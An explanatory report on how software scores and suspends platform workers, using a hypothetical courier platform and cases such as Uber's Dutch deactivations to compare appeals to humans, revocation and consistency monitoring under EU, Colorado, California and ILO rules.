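# Appeal, revocation and consistency monitoring for AI decisions about workers

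## How AI decides about workers, and three ways to check it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to fully or partly automate a manager's tasks, such as assigning, rating, paying or disciplining workers. The definition in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) includes software that doesn't use AI. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms pioneered the practice, and it has since spread to shops, warehouses and hospitals. Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, lists hiring, earnings, working time, safety, promotion, discipline and termination among the matters it can affect. Mistakes by the software can cost people their income. The three main ways to guard against them are letting the worker appeal to a human, revoking the decision or the system's authority to make it, and automatically comparing similar cases over time.

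### One decision, from data to notice

Consider a hypothetical delivery platform with 20,000 couriers. Each courier's phone reports its location and when the courier picks up and delivers each order. The platform adds customer complaints, refunds and the bank account that receives the courier's pay. Once a month, a program uses this record to give each courier a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how likely the courier is to be cheating, for instance by marking orders as delivered and keeping the food. The platform suspends the account of any courier who scores 90 or above, and the courier learns of this from a notice in the app.

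Real platforms keep scores of this kind. In a case that reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, drivers for the ride-hailing company Ola asked to see the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it held on them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary.

A score affects a worker only when it reaches a threshold that the company chooses. If the invented platform lowered its threshold from 90 to 80, it would catch more cheats and suspend more honest couriers without any change to the software. Management decides how many honest people to suspend to catch one more cheat, even where the rest of the process is automated.

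A person may intervene between the threshold and the action, but outsiders find it hard to establish how much that person does. A decision is solely automated if it seriously affects someone and no human has a meaningful part in it, and most of the argument is about the word "meaningful". Uber told a Dutch court that an "Operational Risk team" decided on deactivations (temporary or permanent closures of platform workers' accounts, which end their access to work) after its algorithm had signalled potential fraud. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that the court accepted this because the drivers had not contested it, and concluded that the decisions were not solely automated. In 2023 the Court of Appeal took another view. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it counted deactivation on suspicion among the platforms' automated decisions, along with assigning rides, calculating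 prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores.

The last step is the notice to the worker. Uber told drivers in a message that it had closed their accounts because they had committed fraud. They lost significant income, and WageIndicator's summary of the appeal ruling mentions no personal contact before or after the message. A courier who reads only the word "fraud" cannot tell which order, which day or which fact to dispute. The Uber drivers went to court for that information and obtained a judgment in their favour. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 the court found Uber had failed to comply and ordered €584,000 in penalty payments.

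On the invented platform, 400 couriers get such a notice every month, 2% of the workforce. Of these, 300 cheated and 100 did not, but the platform cannot tell them apart because it has only their high scores. Its managers could say that the system wrongly suspends only one courier in 200, while a union could say that one suspension in four is a mistake, and both would be right. The figures differ so much because honest couriers greatly outnumber cheats, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful suspensions.

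At that rate, the platform makes 1,200 wrongful suspensions a year. If every courier faced the same independent risk each month, each courier's chance of at least one wrongful suspension in a year would be 1 − 0.995¹², or about 6%. The real risk would be spread less evenly, because some kinds of fault repeatedly affect the same people.

### How common such decisions are

Estimates of how many firms use software to manage workers vary widely with the definition and with who answers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the tools. The list is broad enough to include software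 that only records working time, but it leaves out hiring and dismissal. Tools that sanction poor performance were much rarer, at 14% across all six countries, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance.

Workers report less algorithmic management than the OECD found among firms. For *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (2025), Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues surveyed 70,316 people across the EU in late 2024 and early 2025. They asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, did things that managers typically do. Software set the shifts of 24% of workers and allocated the tasks of 21%. It gave points or prizes to 13%, ranked 12% against their colleagues and gave 10% their instructions. For 7%, a low rating could automatically cancel or suspend their shifts. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues attribute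 the OECD's much higher totals to its broader definition. The OECD also counts firms rather than workers, so a firm counts as an adopter even if only one department uses a tool.

The newest figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey, published on 14 October 2026. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21% plan to. The 42% includes companies that use the tools for customer service, the most common use. Among companies that already have the tools, 36% use them to monitor performance and 30% to plan logistics and staff schedules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*. Those shares are roughly 15% and 13% of all the companies surveyed.

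In the same survey, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. These figures rely on employers' descriptions of their own practice, and Uber also described its deactivations as a team's work. Still, 49% of the companies did not trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff. In the OECD's survey, the most common worry among managers who used the tools, raised by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

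The evidence on dismissal consists of individual cases. Current and former Meta employees allege in a lawsuit that the company used AI systems to score, rank and select people for layoffs (ITPro, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, 2026).

### Where the three safeguards act

An appeal is a worker's request that someone with the power to change a decision look at it again. It starts from the notice of the decision and works backwards through a single case. Appeals are one form of human review, in which a person examines an automated output or decision before or after it takes effect. Some laws give workers a right to human review. Appeals work well for suspensions and dismissals but poorly for the most common uses of the software, allocating shifts and tasks, because these seldom produce a notice. A courier whom the program passes over for the well-paid evening hours is not told, and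 so has nothing definite to appeal against.

Revoking a decision means cancelling it and repairing its effects, for example by reinstatement and back pay. An Amsterdam court took the first step when it annulled Uber's automated decisions against a group of drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Reopening a courier's account is not enough if a fraud mark stays on their record, because next month's score will draw on it. The Biden White House's blueprint for automated systems, now archived and without force, addressed this problem by asking organisations to enter the new decision in every part of the system and reverse the effects of the old one.

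Revocation of authority withdraws a system's permission to make or shape a class of decisions. On the invented platform, a score of 95 would no longer trigger a suspension. The EU's AI Act gives the person overseeing a high-risk system a narrower power, applied case by case, to decline to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that power into practical questions for recruiters, such as whether the overseer can correct a misread CV or adjust a ranking. Stopping the system altogether requires someone with the authority to do so. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions name that person in advance and explain how they will reconsider the decisions already made.

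Consistency monitoring automatically compares outcomes for similar cases over time and raises an alarm when they diverge. It runs alongside the path, takes in the scores and suspensions of thousands of couriers over many months, and doesn't require a worker to complain first. One version uses a reference panel, a fixed set of cases that the operator periodically reruns through the system to see whether its answers change. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that, for government agencies, routine monitoring costs less and does less damage than waiting for lawsuits, where an agency checks its system only after someone has been harmed. An alarm doesn't reinstate anyone by itself, so somebody still has to find the cause and use one of the two powers of revocation.

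### Four faults, and who could see them

The 100 wrongful suspensions may have different causes. One is a wrong fact, which is an error in the data about a person. For example, the program might merge a courier's record with that of someone of the same name whom the platform suspended last year. Adams-Prassl describes the same fault in hiring. Firms that search criminal records for employers often send them reports with errors, such as confusing the applicant with someone else, after little or no manual checking.

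A bad rule relies on a measure that is a poor guide to what the company wants to know, even though the data are correct and the software works as intended. If the program treats a long stop at an address as a sign of a faked delivery, it will flag couriers who serve tower blocks with broken lifts. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, points to mentoring and informal leadership, which are left out of performance scores because they are hard to measure. The scores therefore underrate employees who do a lot of either.

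Random variation makes the outcome depend on luck. Some systems, including language models, can give different answers to the same input, which is called run-to-run noise. If a courier's record would score 91 on one run and 88 on the next, and the cutoff falls between those scores, the courier keeps or loses the account by chance. Even when a program always computes the same score from the same record, the result can still depend on luck, because the record may contain random errors, such as a phone's location reading that is a few metres off.

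A system drifts when its treatment of similar cases changes over time without anyone deciding on or approving the change. For example, after a supplier updates the model, couriers might score higher in autumn than they did in spring for the same work. The world can also change while the software stays the same. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may perform poorly on claims involving long COVID. It adds that people may change their behaviour in response to the system.

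| Fault | Could an appeal expose it? | Could consistency monitoring expose it? | What would revocation have to reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Yes, if the notice names the fact, since the courier often knows the truth | Rarely; one bad record hardly moves the totals | The decision and the record behind it |
| Bad rule | Only if the reviewer may question the rule itself | No, if the rule works the same way every month | The system's authority, and past decisions that rest on the rule |
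| Random variation | Hardly; courier and reviewer see a single result | Yes, if the operator runs the same records again | Decisions close to the threshold |
| Drift | Hardly; one case offers no comparison with the past | Yes, given enough cases, or a panel if the system itself has changed | The system's authority until someone finds the cause, and decisions since the change |

An appeal can correct a decision without revealing what caused the error. A reviewer who finds the customer's signature will reinstate the courier whether the high score came from noise or from a new version of the model, and may never learn which. This matters a good deal when the cause is a bad rule, because one courier's successful appeal is evidence that the rule may also misjudge others on the same streets. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* therefore calls for institutions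 to reconsider similarly affected cases when a defect is systemic. Appeals also reveal only errors that harm workers, because a cheat whom the system misses has no reason to appeal.

### Which safeguard should carry the weight

People who prioritize appeals argue that workers know things that are not in any dataset. Critics reply that a courier has lost a week's pay or more by the time anyone reads the appeal. They want a human to decide before any penalty, and they want corroboration, a check that evidence supports the system's output. California adopted a rule of this kind for firing and discipline in 2026, though ITPro notes that the final text dropped protections for gig workers. Others expect errors to get through anyway, so they want decisions and systems that are easy to undo. Advocates of consistency monitoring think the most damaging faults cannot be seen in any single case. Many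 on the union side want workers involved earlier. In Social Europe in November 2026, Aloisi and De Stefano call for collective bargaining over the introduction and design of these systems, arguing that consultation shortly before installation gives workers no real influence.

These views differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes or confirm them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The second is whether wronged workers appeal. If only 20 of the 100 honest couriers do, even a perfect reviewer leaves the other 80 suspended. The third is whether a consistency check can distinguish drift from chance. If the platform suspends 440 couriers next month instead of 400, the model may have drifted, more couriers may have cheated, or the increase may be due to chance.

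## The case for a right to appeal to a human

People who want to rely mainly on appeals start from cases where the worker knows something the platform doesn't. Suppose the invented platform suspends a courier for making long stops at one address. The courier knows that the address is a tower block with a broken lift, but the platform's data doesn't show this, and the easiest way for the platform to find out is to ask the courier.

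Supporters of a right to appeal to a human also make an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. They say a company that takes away someone's income owes that person its reasons and a hearing by somebody who can change the result, even if the result stays the same. Lawyers call this due process. In the United States, constitutional due process binds governments but not private companies, so couriers have a right to it from a platform only if a statute or contract grants one. Kaminski and Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right would supplement audits and other checks on whole systems, which dominated American proposals at the time and which give people no say in their own case.

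How much procedure a decision deserves depends partly on cost. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. The same approach works for the invented platform, where 100 of the 400 couriers suspended each month are honest. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a courier two weeks' pay, or €1,000, and a successful appeal restores it. If all 400 appeal and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 200 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. A reviewer who spotted every honest courier would save couriers €500 per hour of review, while one who spotted only one in ten would save €50, which is not far above what the hour costs. The case for appeals on grounds of accuracy therefore depends heavily on how good the reviewers are.

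People who imagine being subject to an algorithm's decision seem to want roughly what the lawyers propose. For *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked participants to choose between hypothetical review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. This was partly self-interest, since they associated a fair review with a better chance of winning, but they also spoke of dignity and of having someone understand their situation. These preferences don't show that human reviewers are accurate. People also disagree about what a right to contest should include. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller studied submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found the idea in dispute, though what respondents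 described resembled an appeal against a human decision.

Companies object that if a platform explains exactly what triggered a fraud score, the next cheat will avoid the trigger. This objection has some force against publishing the formula and its cutoffs, but much less against telling a courier which order is in question, because a courier who stole the meal already knows which order it was.

### From notice to remedy

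Workers can appeal a decision only if they know about it. The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires platforms to give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. Colorado's statute on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Companies must disclose in advance that they use decision-making software, and a prominent public notice is enough. But they have 30 days after an adverse decision to tell the worker what part the software played in it.

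The reasons have to be specific enough for the worker to answer. If the platform writes that the courier marked an order as delivered at 19:40 on 3 March and that the customer never received it, the courier can look for the photograph taken at the door. The directive also gives the worker a contact person at the platform, who must be able to discuss the facts and circumstances behind the decision.

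Often the worker needs the underlying data as well. If the accusation rests on a phone's location, the courier has to see the trace to notice that it puts the phone in the middle of a river. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, let people obtain the system's output about them and learn how the business used it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's statute lets people correct false facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. A courier could remove the false delivery record but would still need the review to deal with the score of 93 that the program computed from it.

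The worker then replies with any available evidence. Some workers will need help with the language or the form, and some will fear that complaining will make things worse. Under the directive, a representative can make the request on the worker's behalf where national law allows it, and states must protect workers from reprisals. If a worker presents facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using these rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason.

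A reviewer examines the case and must reply in writing by a deadline. The directive requires the reply to be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". For the courier at the tower block, the reply should address the lift. A second message that the system has detected fraud would not meet the standard, and a court could later treat it as evidence that nobody had examined the case.

Finally, if the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it or, where it can't, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which may include changing the system or stopping its use. One courier's appeal could therefore lead to a correction for everyone who delivers to tower blocks. However, these duties apply only when a decision infringes the worker's rights, and a mistaken decision doesn't always do that. A courier suspended over a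 false record can cite data protection law, which requires accurate data, but one penalised under a crude but openly stated rule about long stops may have to find a right that the rule breaches.

### The reviewer and the file

For this purpose, a reviewer is independent if they lose nothing by upholding the appeal. That excludes the person who made the first decision, who would have to admit a mistake, and anyone who answers to that person. It also excludes anyone whose bonus depends on low fraud losses, since every reinstatement is a small risk to that bonus. The platform's own employees can only partly meet this standard, because the platform pays their salaries.

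The laws differ a good deal on how independent the reviewer must be. Article 11 of the directive is headed "Human review", but its text places the duty to review on the platform and doesn't prevent the manager who suspended the courier from answering the appeal. The directive partly makes up for this outside the company by requiring states to provide impartial dispute resolution and letting courts order platforms to hand over evidence. Colorado's regulators paid more attention to the reviewer. Their October draft rules, described in Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), called for protecting reviewers from steering and retaliation. The draft allowed a company to hire an outside reviewer if the contract kept the company from influencing individual reviews and if the company judged the reviewer on general performance, not particular outcomes.

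Even an independent reviewer can do little with too little information. Most people shown only a score of 93, a threshold of 90 and the courier's denial would accept the score, because nothing else in front of them looks like evidence. Colorado's statute best describes what the reviewer needs. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the kinds of data used to produce it and the main factors behind it, though the company can keep its source code and model weights secret.

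For the hypothetical courier, the file would hold the disputed orders, the location trace, the customers' complaints, the factors that raised the score and the courier's own account. It should also record which version of the program produced the score, because the platform may replace that version before anyone reads the appeal. A note on how the program treats other couriers at the same address would help the reviewer spot a bad rule, though no statute compared here requires one.

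Whether a review was genuine is hard to judge from outside. Participants at Colorado's rulemaking hearing in October 2026 asked whether to look at the quality and independence of the review or at whether the reviewer changed the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Outcomes are easier to count but mean little alone. If all 400 suspended couriers appealed, a perfect reviewer would reinstate the 100 who had not cheated. A reviewer who chose 100 couriers at random would have the same reversal rate but would reinstate, on average, 75 cheats.

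### The two European rights

The oldest of these rights is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may still make them if a contract with the person requires it or the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, Article 22(3) requires the company to give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR's general one-month deadline for requests applies, with two more months for complex or numerous requests.

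Kaminski and Urban sort rights to contest by whether the law spells out the steps or leaves them open, and by whether it adds substantive rights to the procedure. Article 22(3) leaves almost everything open, including the reviewer, the file and the remedy, so a company can build a good appeal process or offer only an email address.

The bigger weakness is the word "solely". If a human had a meaningful part in the first decision, Article 22(3) doesn't apply, and the worker loses the right to have a human review that decision. This happened to the Uber drivers in 2021, when the Dutch court accepted that a team at the company had made the decisions, though only the company knows how long that team spent on each case.

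The Platform Work Directive closes this gap for platforms. Article 11 covers any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so workers can still request a review when a human signed off on the decision. It applies to the self-employed as well as to employees, and the platform must reply within two weeks of receiving a request. A separate article requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

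Article 11 leaves national disciplinary and dismissal procedures as they are, and it excludes people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. Roughly, these are people who sell goods or services to consumers through a platform in the course of business. A freelance cleaner who finds households through an app and sets the price plausibly qualifies, while a courier whom the platform pays for each delivery is less likely to. Business users are covered by the 2019 regulation's own provisions on reasons and complaints, but they don't get the two-week reply.

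The more immediate problem for most European couriers is that their country has not yet put the directive into national law. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), citing a count by the news site EUobserver. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *EU*, counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published even a draft by late November.

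A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin can't yet hold a platform to Article 11 and has to rely on the GDPR. The European Commission can take late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Such a fine puts pressure on the government but doesn't compensate the courier. Some of the new laws may also disappoint. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive as cover for weakening labour protection in other sectors.

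### A worldwide minimum

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on platform work. Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers* reports a vote of 406 to 8 with 38 abstentions, and lists the United States among those against. Under Articles 13 to 15, which cover automated management, workers must be able to request a written explanation when an automated decision has a significant adverse outcome. For non-payment, suspension, deactivation or termination, they must also be able to request a review with "appropriate human involvement", in the words of Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026).

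The 187 member states can agree on the word "appropriate" because each can read it differently. A country could require a trained reviewer with the full file, or it could let a clerk approve the system's second answer. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. It will probably matter most where platform workers have no such right, since it gives unions and courts there a text to build on.

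Both the convention and the directive apply only to platform work. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* accepts that platforms urgently needed their own rules but points out that the risks are not limited to platforms. If a supermarket scored its delivery staff with the same program as the invented platform, neither text would entitle those employees to an appeal.

### California and Colorado

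California came close to adopting a detailed appeal procedure for workers. The procedure drafted for SB 7, which the governor vetoed in October 2025, would have given workers 30 days to appeal and employers 14 business days to respond. If the reviewer overturned the decision, the employer would then have had 21 days to correct it. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, this is a rule, because anyone can check whether the employer met the deadlines.

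The state's privacy regulations contain a weaker version. By default, a person can opt out, which means asking the business to make a significant decision without the automated system. The business can choose instead to let people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. In hiring, it may not have to offer either option if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the job and the system works for this purpose without unlawful discrimination.

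The Californian rules also share the GDPR's weakness of applying only when software replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, though this is a stricter test than requiring only a person's signature. Most smaller businesses are also exempt, because the rules cover only companies with annual revenue above about $28 million, personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or income that comes mainly from selling or sharing such data.

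Colorado's right covers more decisions but gives workers less certainty. It applies whenever an automated output is more than a trivial factor in an adverse decision and affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that the statute still covers an employer that has a human review every output. The worker can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

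The implementing rules, which the state adopted on 19 November 2026, determine how much those last words limit the right to review. A company that refuses a review must support the refusal with specific evidence, and the relevant factors include the harm to the person, the cost and the availability of qualified staff, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). At half an hour per case, a large platform would struggle to argue that it can't afford reviews. A small firm whose only manager made the original decision might have a better argument for refusing.

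Colorado's statute would probably not help the invented courier anyway. For work, it covers jobs that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so it does not cover a self-employed courier. It also excludes technology used for fraud prevention. Even an employee with a clear right could not sue under the statute, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the extra work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

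For the moment the attorney general can't act either. xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk, has challenged the law in federal court. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that a court order rules out enforcement for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides on a request from xAI to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that it may not make one. Workers will therefore gain the right on 1 January 2027, but nobody will be able to enforce it on that day.

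### One courier, two procedures

In this example, the courier from the tower block is honest and earns €500 a week. The platform suspends the courier's account on a Monday (day 0) and gives its reasons at once. The courier photographs the broken lift, asks a customer for a statement and appeals on Thursday. The platform takes all the time the law allows, then admits its mistake. The table shows how the case would proceed under Article 11 and under the procedure drafted for SB 7, assuming no public holidays.

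| | Platform Work Directive | SB 7 as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal arrives | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Last day for the answer | Day 17 | Day 23 |
| Last day to put the decision right | Day 14 or day 31 | Day 44 |
| Pay lost by then | €1,000 or about €2,200 | About €3,100 |

The directive has two possible dates because its wording is ambiguous. The platform must rectify the decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". If "the decision" means the suspension, the platform has to reopen the account by day 14, three days before its answer to the appeal is due. If it means the decision on the appeal, the platform has until day 31. The first reading follows the text more closely, since the same sentence uses "the decision" for the one that harmed the worker. The second lets the platform answer the appeal before it has to rectify the decision, and platforms will presumably prefer it.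 National laws could settle which reading applies, a difference of about €1,200 for this courier.

These are the latest dates the rules allow, and a platform could choose to read the appeal on Thursday afternoon. The courier could also lengthen the process. Under SB 7, a courier who spent the full 30 days gathering evidence could have waited until day 71. In Colorado, the October draft of the rules allowed 30 days after the decision for the notice and another 45 days to complete a review, so an employee could wait 75 days plus however long they took to request the review.

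Getting an account back does not necessarily mean recovering the lost pay. The directive requires states to give workers a right to redress, including compensation for the damage, but a courier may have to bring a claim to get it. Article 11 does not require the platform to keep the account open while it reviews its decision, so a courier with rent due on day 10 of the review has to find other work before the answer arrives.

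## The case for a human decision before the penalty

The courier from the tower block won the appeal but went at least two weeks without pay. People who want a human decision before the penalty would let the software flag couriers but keep each account open until a person had looked at the evidence and decided. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, expressed this view when the authority fined Uber in August 2026. The trade news site PPC Land quotes her as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

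An appeal comes only after a worker's income has stopped, and it helps only those who make one. Some workers don't know they can. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land. The survey covered residents in general, though, and someone who has just lost an account has more reason to learn about that right.

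Appeals put the burden of proof on the person harmed. A courier, for example, has to show that an accusation is false, often without seeing the data behind it, while the company can wait. If a person must decide before any penalty, the company has to assemble the evidence before it can act, and it already holds the location trace, the customer's complaint and the courier's history. A stricter version of this view would also require corroboration, so a high score alone would never justify a penalty, even if a person approved it.

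Suppose the invented platform's reviewer recognises 60 of the 100 honest couriers whom the program flags each month. If the review comes before the suspension, those 60 never lose a day's work. If the same reviewer sees only appeals, and 20 honest couriers appeal, 12 get their accounts back after a gap and the other 88 stay suspended. But reviewing all 400 flagged cases at half an hour each takes 200 hours, while reviewing appeals from 20 honest couriers and, say, 30 cheats takes only 25. Appeals help more honest couriers per hour of review. Reviewing first is worth the extra hours mainly because it reaches people who would never have appealed.

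Companies object that cheats can keep cheating while their accounts stay open for review. If each review adds a day and each of the 300 cheats steals one €15 meal in that time, the delay costs €4,500 a month. Without the review, the 60 honest couriers would have lost €60,000, at €1,000 for each wrongful suspension. This comparison leaves out the cheats whom the reviewer clears by mistake, but for small frauds the delay looks worth its cost. When a passenger accuses a driver of assault, however, few people would want the account to stay open until Monday morning. For such cases, a platform could keep a reviewer on duty at night or suspend the driver on pay, as employers often do with employees under investigation.

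### What "solely" means in the GDPR

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition on solely automated decisions, so a company can break it even if no worker complains. The article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, which sounds like something a worker has to invoke. People who worry about workers who never contest decisions have reason to prefer the Court's reading.

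The prohibition has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that legislation authorises. Consent is a weak basis at work, because a courier who refuses may lose the job. A platform would also struggle to argue that its contract with a courier requires automation when a human could do the checking in 200 hours a month. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to rewrite Article 22 could remove that obstacle. Under the proposed text, as PPC Land explains, a company could decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision.

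The EU's data protection regulators, in guidelines finalised in 2018, rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let any company avoid Article 22 by having someone press a button. They wrote that a company cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, which have had to decide for themselves how much involvement is enough.

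### Scores that someone else relies on

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

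The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would owe the borrower no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could give her none because it didn't know how the score worked.

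The same division of labour exists in employment. A delivery platform might buy its fraud scores from a specialist firm and have a manager close the account of almost every worker who scores above 90. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the firm's calculation of the score could be a prohibited automated decision, even though a manager signed every closure.

It's less clear that the ruling helps when one company both computes the score and makes the decision. The Court wanted to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by splitting a decision into steps, and a single company can do that too. But the gap in explanations doesn't arise in that case, because the company knows how its own program works. The Court also didn't define what it means to draw "strongly" on a score. A manager who follows the score 98 times in 100 surely does, but it's unclear from the ruling whether one who follows it 70 times does.

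### The Amsterdam rulings of 2023

On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers with the support of a British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. One case concerned drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. The court had to decide whether particular people at Uber had done enough for the closures to count as human decisions.

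Uber argued that a team of specialists made these decisions, a defence the lower court had accepted in 2021. The Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the team did. Employees at an Uber office in Kraków had made the decisions without hearing the drivers, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, or how far their own judgment had affected the result. The court concluded that their involvement was not much more than a symbolic act, and so treated the deactivations as solely automated.

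Under this test, the company must prove what the reviewer contributed, and job titles and flow charts would not be enough. Placing the burden on the company is sensible because a driver cannot know whether someone in Kraków spent an hour on the case or ten seconds.

The drivers won an explanation of the reasoning behind their deactivations. The court would not let Uber withhold everything as a trade secret, given how an unexplained dismissal affects a driver. But the information was slow to arrive. On top of the €584,000 penalty of October 2023, the court ordered Uber to pay €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), which counts two drivers in the case. If workers have to go to court to enforce a ban on automated dismissal, the ban has much the same drawback as an appeal, because they lose their income long before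 the judgment.

### The Dutch fine of 2026

The Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. A regulator can act without a worker having to sue, but this case began when 171 French drivers complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The CNIL's account, *Automated decisions* (2026), dates the complaint to 2020. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

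The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* contains the authority's summary of its decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and made the deactivation permanent if the low ratings persisted. The authority found that Uber had made these decisions entirely automatically, in breach of Article 22, and had told drivers too little about them, in breach of Article 13. It also noted that Uber had since stopped.

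The suspected frauds were ordinary. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* mentions drivers who seemed to take needless detours to raise the fare, or to accept trips they didn't intend to complete. Both can have innocent explanations that a location trace may not show, such as a closed road or a passenger who never turned up.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. A spokesperson said the temporary fraud suspensions ended in 2021 and the deactivations based on ratings ended in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*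 (2026). Uber says its policies now include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. The Swiss association PersonalData.IO, which helped the French drivers get their data, says in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) that drivers had no warning and no chance to appeal.

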